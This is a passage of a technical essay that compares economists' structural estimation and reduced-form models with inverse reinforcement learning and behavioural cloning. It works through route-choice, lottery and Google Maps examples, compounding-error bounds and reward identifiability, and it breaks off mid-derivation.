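# Structural estimation and reduced-form prediction as a guide to reward learning versus imitation

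## Two ways to learn from behaviour, in economics and in machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses what someone does to infer what they want. It starts from a record of choices, such as the turns a taxi driver took over a year, and produces a reward function, a formula that scores each possible choice. A machine can then use those scores to plan, including in places where the driver never went. In imitation, the simpler alternative, the machine copies the choices without inferring a reward function.

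Economists have argued over a similar pair of methods since the 1940s. In structural estimation, they estimate the preferences and beliefs that generate people's choices, so that they can predict those choices under new conditions. A reduced form summarises how choices depend on observed conditions, without a model of preferences. Structural work is slower and needs more assumptions, but its defenders argue that a model of what people want will keep predicting their choices under conditions nobody has yet observed. Machine learning researchers make nearly the same claim for learned rewards. The two problems are mathematically similar, and how much these researchers can borrow from economics depends on how close that similarity is.

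### A commuter with two routes

Take a commuter who drives to work. The commuter is the demonstrator, meaning the person or system whose recorded choices the learner has to go on. At each junction the driver is in some state: a location, a time of day, the traffic in view. The actions are the roads out of the junction. Where an action leads is partly a matter of luck, since a road that was clear yesterday may have a jam today, and the dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at this junction, at eight o'clock, take the bridge seven times in ten". (Economists use the same word for taxes and regulations. Below it always means a decision rule.)

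The reward, which economists call utility, is a number for each state and action. For the commuter it might be minus the minutes on a stretch of road, minus something for a toll, plus a little for a view of the river. Drivers care about the whole trip, not only the next stretch, so both fields assume that the demonstrator tries to maximize the discounted sum r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where a discount factor β between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the framework both fields use.

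There are two ways to learn from a year of this commuter's trips. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses the trips to learn to predict the action from the state, and the result is a cloned policy. Reward learning first looks for a reward that would explain the trips, then plans with it, computing the policy that earns the most of that reward under the dynamics that now apply. When it learns from demonstrations, reward learning is called inverse reinforcement learning.

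The two approaches give different results when the source environment, where the trips took place, differs from the target environment, where someone wants to use the result. Suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes, the tunnel takes 22, and the driver chooses the bridge on 73 per cent of mornings. Then roadworks add six minutes to the bridge. A cloned policy that takes only the location and the hour as inputs still predicts the bridge 73 per cent of the time. Someone who has estimated how strongly the driver dislikes lost minutes can recalculate with the bridge at 26 minutes, and gets 12 per cent (the formula comes below). The whole argument is about transfer, which means performing well or predicting correctly in a changed environment like this one.

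The method's largest published application, as far as Rawat and Rust (2026) know, is also in route choice. Their survey of both literatures, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a Google Maps project in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a route reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The recommended routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

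### The economists' pair

The textbook meaning of "reduced form" is narrower than the everyday one. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, defines it as a mapping, obtained by solving the underlying model, from the variables the model takes as given and unobserved influences to the outcomes the model explains. The commuter's policy fits this definition well enough because it is the solution to the driver's problem, which the reward and the dynamics define. Rawat and Rust call it a reduced-form model for that reason. Structural estimation, in Haile's definition, targets features of the process that the analyst assumes will stay the same under the change of interest. For example, a dislike of lost minutes is structural with respect to roadworks only if the roadworks don't change that dislike.

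Car taxes in Denmark show why structural estimation is useful. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied so little that summarising past purchases cannot show the effects of a much lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose study Rawat and Rust use as their leading example, estimated what Danish households want from cars under the high tax and then recomputed the whole car market at other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

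Rawat and Rust state the parallel outright: structural estimation stands to reduced-form econometrics as inverse reinforcement learning stands to imitation.

| In economics | In machine learning | What the analyst learns | What happens when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced form | Imitation, including behavioural cloning | A policy | The policy stays as it was and responds only to inputs that varied in the data |
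| Structural estimation | Reward learning, including inverse reinforcement learning | A reward, sometimes with the demonstrator's beliefs | Someone solves the decision problem again under the new dynamics |

In the first row, a clone would also have moved away from the bridge if its inputs had included travel times and its data had included enough mornings with a slow bridge. Haile makes the same point for economics, where a reduced form supports the counterfactuals that leave its mapping unchanged.

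### Why the two models give the same probabilities

The analogy between the two fields is a mathematical identity, at least for the most widely used model on each side, and the proof is short.

Both fields need to explain why a driver takes different roads in the same state. A driver who simply maximised the discounted reward would always take the same road in a given state, except when options tie. A model built on that assumption gives probability zero to some choices that real drivers make, so it cannot explain the data.

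Economists attribute this to things the driver knows and the records omit. On a given morning, for example, the driver may have an errand on the far side of the tunnel. Let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The driver adds a private shock ε(a) to each road's value and takes the road with the largest total, Q(s,a) + ε(a). John Rust's dynamic models of the late 1980s, which extended Daniel McFadden's earlier work on one-off choices, assume that the shocks are independent across roads and mornings and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability that a Gumbel variable centred on v falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − v)/σ)), where σ sets the spread. The largest total falls below x only if every road's total does, so the probability of this is the product of such terms.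 Multiplying them adds up the inner exponentials, so the largest total also follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). If the shocks average zero, this expression is the expected value of being in the state and having the choice. A standard integral over the same distributions gives the probability that any particular road has the largest total.

In the machine-learning version, the demonstrator chooses at random on purpose, not because of hidden errands, and receives a bonus for doing so. The bonus is σ times the entropy of the policy, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In each state the demonstrator picks the probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus this bonus. At the maximum, Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) must be the same for every action, since otherwise shifting a little probability from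 one action to another would raise the objective. Solving for π makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), and substituting this into the objective again gives σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

Both routes therefore end in the same equations:

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Here p(s′|s,a) is the dynamics and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The first line is the soft Bellman equation, called "soft" because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the ordinary maximum as σ goes to zero. The second line is the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit. A demonstrator who follows it makes soft-optimal choices.

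*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) completes the argument for σ = 1 by showing that the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, because each application of the equation shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor β. The same reward, dynamics and discount factor therefore produce the same policy under either account, so no one could distinguish the two accounts from a record of states and actions, however long.

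The commuter's numbers come from this rule. Suppose the reward is minus the minutes travelled, and the trip ends once the driver has picked a road. The bridge's two-minute advantage and 73 per cent share imply σ = 2, because 1/(1 + exp(−2/2)) is 0.73. After the roadworks the bridge is four minutes slower than the tunnel, and its share is 1/(1 + exp(4/2)), or 0.12. Before the roadworks, the value of having both roads open is −19.4, slightly better than the −20 of the bridge alone. An economist would explain the gain by the mornings on which an errand made the tunnel worthwhile. In the entropy version, the average trip takes 20.5 minutes and the entropy bonus offsets about 1.2 of them. The two accounts agree because the average hidden shock on the road the driver takes equals the entropy bonus.

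The match extends to how researchers fit the model of behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) compared Rust's nested fixed point algorithm with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart developed some two decades later without reference to it. Rust's algorithm searches for the reward under which the observed choices are most likely. Ziebart's searches for the most random policy whose totals of minutes, tolls and other features match the demonstrator's. When the reward is a weighted sum of these features, both algorithms make the same adjustment to the weights at every step, based on the gap between the demonstrator's feature totals and the model's, and they stop at the same weights. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger had already noticed the connection in a 2017 paper and borrowed one of the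 economists' faster methods.

The identity depends on the Gumbel shocks. Rawat and Rust note that the neat formulas disappear if the shocks are normally distributed. The identity also doesn't cover all of inverse reinforcement learning. The field's first algorithms, for example, looked for a reward that made the demonstrator beat every alternative by a margin. Even where the identity holds, the two interpretations differ, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. The data cannot show which interpretation is right, but the difference matters in practice. If the spread in the driver's choices reflects real errands, a machine that takes the bridge every morning loses something the driver valued, but if the spread is only a modelling device, the machine loses nothing.

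### The promise, and a warning from inside the field

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem for machine learning and argued for rewards as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in *Learning from humans*, an explainer in the magazine The Gradient). Succinctness is easy to grant, since a policy for the commuter needs a probability for every junction and hour, while the reward may need three weights. Transferability requires more, because the reward must hold in the new place and must have been identifiable from the data collected in the old one.

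The economists' version is older. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the equations economists fit to behaviour are decision rules suited to past conditions. He argued that these equations fail when a government changes those conditions, because "optimal decision rules vary systematically" with them. Lucas credited Jacob Marschak's 1953 essay with anticipating the criticism, and Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, traces it further back to Trygve Haavelmo and Ragnar Frisch.

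Showing that summaries of behaviour break does not show that structural models hold, and economists have been cautious about whether they do. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, called the empirical record of the structural approach "at best, mixed" and observed that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters. Fifteen years later Rust, a structural econometrician, thought it was still unclear whether such models had made forecasts of the effects of government measures more reliable, though he could point to some successes. The argument that machine learning takes from economics is therefore strong in principle, but its record in practice is uneven.

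Rawat and Rust also explain how the promise can fail even when the model fits perfectly. Many rewards can account for the same behaviour, so the analyst has to add assumptions that the data cannot check. Their example is a self-driving car whose reward is estimated from city driving. If the estimate mixes what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city and badly on country roads, where traffic moves differently. In their words, "misidentified structural models may be subject to the same problems" as reduced forms and behavioural cloning. The estimated reward is then only a summary of old behaviour, and solving the decision problem again does not fix it.

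### Predicting people, or directing a machine

Up to this point an economist and an engineer could share the same data, equations and estimates, but they differ in what they do next. According to Rawat and Rust, economists want accurate inference so that they can evaluate changes in advance, while machine-learning researchers want to automate tasks such as driving without programming them by hand.

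An economist who has estimated the commuters' reward can forecast the effect of the roadworks by solving the model for the commuters' policy. The commuters still make their own choices, so if the estimate is off, the forecast will be wrong, and traffic counts will show by how much. An engineer solves the same equations but uses the resulting policy to control a car. Errors in the estimated reward then become errors in how the car drives, and planning can make them worse by selecting actions whose reward was overestimated.

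Economists also rank options by estimated welfare, as the Danish study did with tax rates, so the distinction is not absolute. But they usually compare a few options, and Danish households still decide for themselves whether to buy a car.

The two uses also call for different measures of success. A forecast is good when the predicted shares match the observed ones. A machine's policy is judged by regret, the true reward lost by following it instead of the best policy. An estimate can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It can get the bridge's share wrong by twenty points and cause no regret, as long as it still correctly ranks the bridge as the better road. An estimate that leaves out drivers' dread of an unlit mountain pass can forecast commuters' choices almost perfectly while the pass is too slow for anyone to take, but it will send the car over the pass on the first morning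 that route is quickest.

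## Deciding whether the new setting calls for a reward at all

A reward is harder to learn than a policy and rests on more assumptions, so it makes sense to ask first whether the task needs one. Jacob Marschak's 1953 essay gives a rule that economists now call Marschak's Maxim, which is to estimate only what the question requires. Someone forecasting tomorrow's traffic on the commuter's bridge needs only the share of mornings on which drivers take it, if the roads haven't changed. If the bridge will be slow tomorrow, and the records include other slow mornings, a curve relating that share to travel times is enough. The forecaster needs to know how much drivers dislike a lost minute only if tomorrow's conditions are outside the range of the records.

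Under the rule, a reward can also be needed when the setting stays the same. Suppose the city wants to know what the tunnel is worth to the commuter who takes the bridge on 73 per cent of mornings. With the numbers used earlier, the value is −19.4 minutes with both roads open and −20 with only the bridge, so the tunnel is worth about 0.6 minutes a morning. A list of shares does not contain that figure. Rawat and Rust count welfare questions like this one among those that researchers cannot answer with reduced forms.

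### What can change

In most uses of a learned policy or reward, the target environment differs somehow from the source environment, and how much a reward helps depends on the kind of difference.

| What is new | A cloned policy | A learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Works wherever the demonstrations cover the states it reaches | Works there too, and further afield if the same features matter |
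| Dynamics that varied in the data | Works if its inputs include the dynamics | Works, often no better |
| Dynamics never seen | Stays as it was | Gives a new answer, which is right only if the data determined the reward |
| An extra action | Has no prediction for it | Can score it from its features |
| Discount factor | Stays as it was | Gives a new answer if the analyst knows the old discount factor |
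| Goal | Needs the goal as an input, and data on many goals | Needs only a new goal term |

A new starting state is the mildest change. If the reward and the dynamics stay the same, the demonstrator follows the same policy however the trip began. A commuter who sets out from a friend's house will behave at the bridge junction as on any other morning, and a clone will predict that correctly. But if no recorded trip passed through the streets around the friend's house, those streets lie outside the support of the data (the states and actions that the demonstrations cover). A reward based on travel time and tolls still applies there, because those streets have travel times and tolls too, but a reward with a separate number for every street does not, because the missing numbers cannot be estimated from the data.

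The case for learning a reward is clearer when the new setting adds actions, though the forecasts need care. Suppose the city builds a second bridge next to the first, also 20 minutes long. The clone has never seen anyone take it and gives it no probability. The learned reward scores it at −20, like the old bridge, and the softmax rule then gives each bridge 42 per cent of mornings and the tunnel 16 per cent, down from 27. The tunnel's new share is probably too low. If the driver used the tunnel because of errands on its far side, those errands would remain, and the tunnel would keep its 27 per cent. The error comes from assuming that the hidden shocks are independent across roads, when two adjacent bridges surely share most of theirs. It doesn't matter for a car that only needs a good route, since either bridge will do, but it could badly mislead a city planner who is deciding whether to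 keep the tunnel open.

The owner of a machine may want it to give more weight to later costs, such as tyre wear, than the driver it learned from did, which means raising the discount factor β. A policy cloned from the driver includes the driver's impatience, and nobody can remove it. With a reward, the planner can solve the problem again with a higher β, but only if the analyst already knew the driver's β. A driver who brakes hard may be impatient or may not mind paying for tyres, and these two explanations lead to different plans when β is raised.

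A new goal is often a new destination for someone with the same tastes. A planner can change the destination and keep the rest of the reward. A clone must take the destination as an input and be trained on enough trips to enough different places. Tastes can also change, for example when an employer starts paying the tolls. A learned reward helps in that case only if the dislike of tolls is a separate term that someone can delete.

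### A fork whose roads can swap

The argument for learning a reward rests mostly on cases where the dynamics change, and an example with a single fork is enough to show how that argument can succeed or fail.

A traveller comes to a fork. With probability p the left road leads to town A and the right road to town B, and otherwise the roads lead the other way round. The traveller knows p. The traveller may care about the roads themselves (the left one has a view), about the towns, or about both. Write u for the liking of a road and v for the liking of a town. The long-run values of the two actions are

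Q(left) = u(left) + p·v(A) + (1 − p)·v(B)

Q(right) = u(right) + p·v(B) + (1 − p)·v(A)

Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, the difference between these values is the log-odds of left, the logarithm of the probability of left divided by the probability of right. Subtracting gives

log-odds of left = x + (2p − 1)y, where x = u(left) − u(right) and y = v(A) − v(B)

Here x is the traveller's liking for the left road itself, and y is the traveller's liking for A over B. Suppose p was 1 in every recorded trip, so left always led to A, and the traveller went left 88.1 per cent of the time. The log-odds of going left are then 2, so x + y = 2. The records contain no other information about x and y, however many trips there are.

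Now the roads swap destinations, so p = 0 and left always leads to B. A cloned policy still predicts left 88.1 per cent of the time. Someone who assumes that travellers care only about where they end up will set x = 0 and y = 2, get log-odds of −2, and predict left 11.9 per cent of the time. Either forecast may be right. The clone's is correct if the traveller likes the view and has no preference between the towns (x = 2, y = 0). If x = 1 and y = 1, the traveller goes left 50 per cent of the time. A traveller who dislikes the left road but took it to reach A (x = −1, y = 3) now goes left 1.8 per cent of the time. All of these rewards fit the records perfectly, an example of a general ambiguity in rewards.

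Planning afresh helps a machine only if it has the right reward to plan with. A wrong turn loses 2 units of reward whether the traveller cares only about the towns or only about the roads. In the first case, a machine that copies the old habit goes left on 88.1 per cent of trips after the swap and loses 1.76 units per trip on average. In the second, a machine that plans with the towns-only reward goes right every time and loses 2 units on every trip.

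A second value of p would settle the matter. Suppose the records also include trips with p = 0.5, when both roads are equally likely to lead to either town. The term in y disappears, and the log-odds equal x. If the traveller goes left on 73.1 per cent of those trips, then x = 1, so y = 1, and the forecast for p = 0 is 50 per cent. But a clone that takes p as an input and fits the log-odds as a straight line in p now makes the same forecast, because its line passes through both points. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that reduced-form models in economics can use past variation in the same way.

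Two values of p that are close together help much less, whichever method one uses. If the second value is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the forecast for p = 0 extends the line to ten times the distance between the two observed points. An error of 0.1 in the second log-odds then moves the forecast log-odds by 1, which would change a forecast probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent.

The clone also relies partly on theory in this example. The line is straight because the traveller weighs each town by its probability. A flexible clone, such as a neural network, isn't restricted to straight lines, so if it is trained on only two values of p, it might predict almost anything at a third.

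The structural forecast also depends on the traveller knowing about the swap. On the first morning after the roads change places, a traveller who has not heard will go left 88.1 per cent of the time whatever x and y are, and the clone's forecast will be exactly right. A machine that knows about the swap and plans for the traveller's benefit should still use the new p.

If the records contain only one value of p, it is often possible to collect data at a second. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, treats forecasting the effects of untried measures as a task for structural models. The rival approach, programme evaluation, estimates the effects of measures that have already been introduced. According to Heckman, it can handle an untried measure only through a "demonstration program", which means putting the measure into practice and observing the results. This is slow and expensive for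 a tax, but for the fork it only requires asking the traveller to make a few trips after the swap. A week of trips may take less work than learning a reward, and the result will certainly be easier to check.

### Where the reward keeps its advantage

At a single decision point, a behavioral clone with the right inputs can do as well as a learned reward. It does worse when the change in setting is too complicated to express as one number.

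With x = 1, y = 1 and p back at 1, left leads to A and the traveller goes left 88.1 per cent of the time. Suppose someone now builds a road from B to A, and other trips have shown that the traveller dislikes such a road by 0.5 units. If the value of B itself is 0 and the value of A is 1, a traveller who reaches B can now stay, for 0, or drive on to A, for 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By the formula for the value of having a choice, being at B is now worth log(exp(0) + exp(0.5)) = 0.97. The advantage of A over B shrinks from 1 to 0.03, so the log-odds of left fall from 2 to 1.03 and the share of travellers going left falls to 74 per cent. The clone with p as its input still predicts 88.1 per cent, because p has not changed.

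One could add the new road to the clone's inputs, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more roads change. A traveller's choice at the first fork depends on every fork that follows. Ten forks with two possible settings each have 1,024 combinations, and the clone needs trips under enough of them to learn how they interact. The planner needs the traveller's preferences for the roads and towns, which it can combine for any map. A large enough clone could in principle learn to do the planner's calculation, but it would need trips from a great many maps. The case for learning a reward is strongest when the data determine many small preferences and the new setting rearranges the parts they apply to.

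A change in the discount factor can show the same thing with only one fork. Suppose the traveller reaches the town one step after choosing the road, and we want a forecast for someone half as patient. The liking for A now counts half as much, so the log-odds of going left at p = 1 are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and 81.8 per cent go left. The clone's fitted line contains all the numbers in this calculation, since its slope depends on y. But halving the slope makes sense only if we interpret it as a liking for something that comes later, and interpreting it that way is already structural estimation.

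### Errors that compound

Another reason to go beyond cloning applies even when the environment stays the same. No clone is perfect, and after a wrong turn it may end up on a street the demonstrator never used, where it has no data to go on and is likely to go wrong again. Researchers call this compounding error.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded the loss from a clone's errors in 2010. Suppose a trip has H steps, each worth up to one unit of reward, and the clone errs with probability ε at each step of the demonstrator's usual route. In the worst case, the first error loses the reward for that step and every later one, so an error at step t loses H − t + 1 units. The total expected loss is then at most about εH²/2, which grows with the square of the trip's length. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) reports that an average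 drive in its data covers 99.5 road segments. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst-case loss averages 4.9 units for a 100-step trip and 18.8 for a 200-step trip. If the clone could return to the route immediately after each error, the losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

This was a standard objection to cloning for years, and Barnes and colleagues repeat it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is weaker than people had thought. They accept that the worst case exists, since Ross and Bagnell constructed it with only three states. But they found that much of the quadratic growth comes from one way of training the clone, which counts its wrong actions one step at a time.

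Their alternative is the logarithmic loss, which practitioners already use widely. It adds up −log π(a|s) over the steps of a trip, and this sum is minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone would make all of the demonstrator's choices on that trip. A policy that leaves the demonstrator's route on a sizeable share of trips will therefore score badly, whether the trips are long or short. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner picks from a finite list Π of candidate policies that includes the right one. After n recorded trips, the share of trips on which the clone departs from the demonstrator at all is then of the order of log|Π|/n. A trip with a departure loses at most R, the largest total reward that a trip can yield. The expected loss compared with the demonstrator is therefore of the order of

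R · log|Π| / n

The length of the trip does not appear in this expression. If every step is worth up to one unit, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H, rather than H² as in the older analysis. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues trained clones on trips of different lengths while keeping the total reward on the same scale. The loss did not grow with length, and in the Atari game it fell slightly.

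The conditions on this result matter when learning from people. The list of candidates has to include the demonstrator's policy, and the clone has to use one rule for the whole trip, because quadratic growth returns with a separate rule for each step. If the demonstrator chooses at random, as a soft-optimal one does, and every step carries reward, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. It disappears under a further condition, roughly that no single mistake loses much reward. The commuter with hidden errands therefore falls under the less favourable result, though one wrong turn on an ordinary road network loses little.

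An algorithm called DAgger also offers a remedy, without using a reward. The learner drives and the demonstrator says at each junction what they would have done, so the data come to include the streets where the clone's mistakes lead. When a single mistake loses at most μ units, provided the demonstrator takes over afterwards, DAgger's loss is of the order of μH · log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, asking the demonstrator in this way cannot improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss. They add that it probably helps in practice, for reasons that the theory is still too coarse to capture.

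Reward learning handles compounding error by planning from wherever the machine has ended up, as a satnav recalculates after a missed exit. This works, but it requires a model of the dynamics on unfamiliar streets. A better loss function or a few hours of the demonstrator's corrections would usually be easier to try first. Neither helps much if the roads change, because all these bounds compare the clone with the demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

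### A test with lotteries

Machine learning now predicts many kinds of human behaviour better than classic economic models do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages. Such results do not bear directly on the economists' promise, which concerns conditions that differ from those in the data.

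Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) tested this promise in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They collected data on 44 groups of experimental subjects from 14 earlier papers. For each of several lotteries with two possible prizes, subjects had stated a certainty equivalent, the sure sum of money they considered as good as the lottery. The task was to predict these sums from the prizes and their probabilities.

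This kind of lottery is similar to the fork. Its probabilities correspond to the dynamics, since they govern which prize follows from the choice, and its prizes correspond to the towns. A model that takes p as an input but has no theory of preferences corresponds to the clone.

The study used two economic models: expected utility theory, which has one parameter for risk aversion, and cumulative prospect theory, whose four parameters also allow for people giving too much or too little weight to probabilities. It also used two general-purpose methods that involve no economic theory. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression predicts from the most similar cases in the data.

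When each model learned from a random nine tenths of a group's answers and predicted the remaining tenth, both general-purpose methods had slightly lower errors than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

The order reversed when the models learned from one group and predicted another. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error that any of the models reached when fitted directly to the target group, so that 1 means nothing lost in the move. Across all the pairs of groups, the 5th and 95th percentiles were:

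| Model | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02 | 5.33 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The methods do about equally well when a transfer goes smoothly, but they differ in how large their errors get when it goes badly. The random forest had a lower error than prospect theory in about 35 per cent of the pairs, though rarely by much, and in the worst pair its error was more than 30 times as large. Expected utility had the largest errors within groups but the lowest 95th percentile of transfer error.

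The economic models' advantage comes from extending to new lotteries and has little to do with new people. Andrews and colleagues checked this with data from 30 samples in different countries, nearly all of whose subjects had valued the same 28 lotteries. If the random forest had fallen behind because flexible methods pick up quirks of the people they learn from, it should have done badly here too, but it did about as well as the economic models. When the researchers instead trained on the answers to one lottery and predicted the answers to another, the economic models' advantage was even larger than in the main test.

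In their example, someone values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. An expected utility model fitted to that one answer predicts a value of just under 11 for a lottery that pays 20 with probability one tenth and 10 otherwise. A decision tree fitted to the same answer predicts 3 again, although the new lottery never pays less than 10.

This agrees with what happens at the fork. Where the data cover the conditions of interest, a clone with the right inputs does as well as a model of preferences. In the lottery data, the random forest did worst when it was trained on groups that had seen only one pair of prizes. Its average error was then about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for all other training groups. The gap narrowed when the models were trained on three groups instead of one.

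I would not want to stretch the result too far.

The subjects made one choice at a time, with the probabilities printed in front of them, so nobody had to plan ahead or guess at the dynamics. Both theories are also specifically models of choice under risk, while the general-purpose methods were run with their default settings. The statistical guarantee behind the percentiles assumes that a new group resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones. In an earlier version under the same title, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) noted that forecasts of untried changes are unlikely to meet this assumption. One of their examples is Daniel McFadden's forecast of demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's then-new rapid transit system. Testing such forecasts in the same way would take many pairs of data sets from before and after a change.

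In a second comparison with a similar result, cited by Andrews and colleagues, Michael Gechter and others found that structural models gave better recommendations for cash-transfer programmes in new places than general-purpose methods did. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network that combines the two approaches by training first on artificial data from a structural model and then on real data. It priced options much better than either the structural model or a network without the economics.

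### A test on the world's roads

The Google Maps project is far larger than the lottery study but provides weaker evidence about changed dynamics. Barnes and colleagues split two weeks of trips by date, learned the reward from some days, and tested it on others. They counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driver's actual route exactly.

The main baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it matched 42.8 per cent of car trips and the learned reward matched 49.6 per cent, which is the 16 per cent relative improvement. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and scooters in a smaller set of test cities, because worldwide data on two-wheelers were not available. The other baselines were the plain fastest route and several older methods of reward learning. The new method beat the best of these by less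 than half a percentage point.

Barnes and colleagues left a cloned policy out of the comparison, mainly because each destination makes a slightly different decision problem. A table of rewards needs one entry for each state and action, but a table of policies needs a separate entry for each destination as well, which makes it 200 million times larger on a network of 200 million road segments. A reward also lets the company score every segment in advance and then find routes with a fast algorithm, whereas a policy would have to run at every step of every request. These are good reasons to prefer a reward even if a cloned policy predicted drivers equally well.

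The dynamics did not change either, because the training and test trips used the same road network, with travel times estimated from past traffic. Much of the gain also came from reward adjustments for individual road segments, which could not transfer to another network. In the test cities, the baseline matched 42.7 per cent of car trips. A reward that was a weighted sum of road features raised this to 45.5 per cent, and one that gave each segment its own adjustment raised it to 49.3 per cent. Some of these adjustments corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes, and the learned reward compensated for the error. That helps drivers in Nottingham, but the adjustment applies only to that road and would be no use for a newly built one.

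Barnes and colleagues tested rewards outside the regions where they had learned them, and accuracy fell. They attributed this to local preferences and rejected the idea of training in one area and using the result worldwide. Testing the economists' promise would instead require data on trips from before and after a major bridge closed. Researchers would then compare how well a learned reward and a clone that takes travel times as inputs predict where the traffic went.

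## What demonstrations from one environment leave undecided

The trips recorded at the fork are equally consistent with a traveller who likes the left road and one who likes the town it leads to. Every environment has an ambiguity of this kind. For soft-optimal demonstrators, it can be written exactly in one line, which we can use to work out which questions about a new environment can be answered from the demonstrations. Cloning also amounts to choosing a particular reward, although it seems not to use one.

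### Rewards that fit equally well

With σ = 1, taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since V(s) is the same for every action, any two actions a and b satisfy

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Unlimited demonstrations would give the left-hand side exactly. They therefore determine how much better one action is than another in the same state, counting everything that follows. They do not determine how good the state itself is, or how much of an action's long-run value comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads. (Fixing σ at 1 only chooses a unit. Doubling the reward and σ together changes no probability, so no data could separate them.)

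Now choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

The soft Bellman equation for this new reward has the solution V − h. Substituting V − h for V in the formula for Q makes the future-value term β times the average of V − h. The two averages of h then cancel, leaving Q(s,a) − h(s). The value of every action in a state falls by h(s), so the choice probabilities don't change. This reward transformation is called potential shaping, and Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it never alters the best policy either.

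Potential shaping adds the expected value of βh(s′) to the driver's reward for each move, where s′ is the state the move leads to, and subtracts h(s′) from the reward at the next step. The next step's reward is discounted by β, so the two terms cancel. Only the subtraction of h at the starting state remains, and no choice can alter it.

No other change to the reward fits the same behaviour. If two rewards produce the same policy, then Q − V equals log π for both, so their Q functions differ by the same amount as their V functions. This amount, h, depends only on the state, and the formula for r_h follows. Kang credits the result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for economists' models in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021. In an environment with 1,000 states and four actions, the reward has 4,000 values, but the policy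 has only 3,000 independent ones because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The values of h account for the other 1,000.

None of this matters while the machine stays in the source environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator put every possible policy in the same order there, from best to worst. (A demonstrator who never makes a mistake is less informative. The fitting rewards then agree on the best policies but usually not on the order of the rest, because the data contain no sign of how bad the rejected actions were.)

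### The term that new dynamics leave behind

Suppose a driver at a junction can take the motorway or a back road. The back road always leads to open road beyond the hills. The motorway has a 90 per cent chance of leading there and a 10 per cent chance of leading into a jam. The driver takes the motorway 80 per cent of the time and has no further choices. Then roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 50 per cent, and the driver knows it.

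Write λ(s′|s,a) for the new dynamics. For the loan to cancel in the target environment, the advance would have to be an average over the new odds. But r_h contains the average over the old ones. Adding and subtracting the new average gives

r_h(s,a) = [ r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ λ(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s) ] + β Σₛ′ h(s′) [ p(s′|s,a) − λ(s′|s,a) ]

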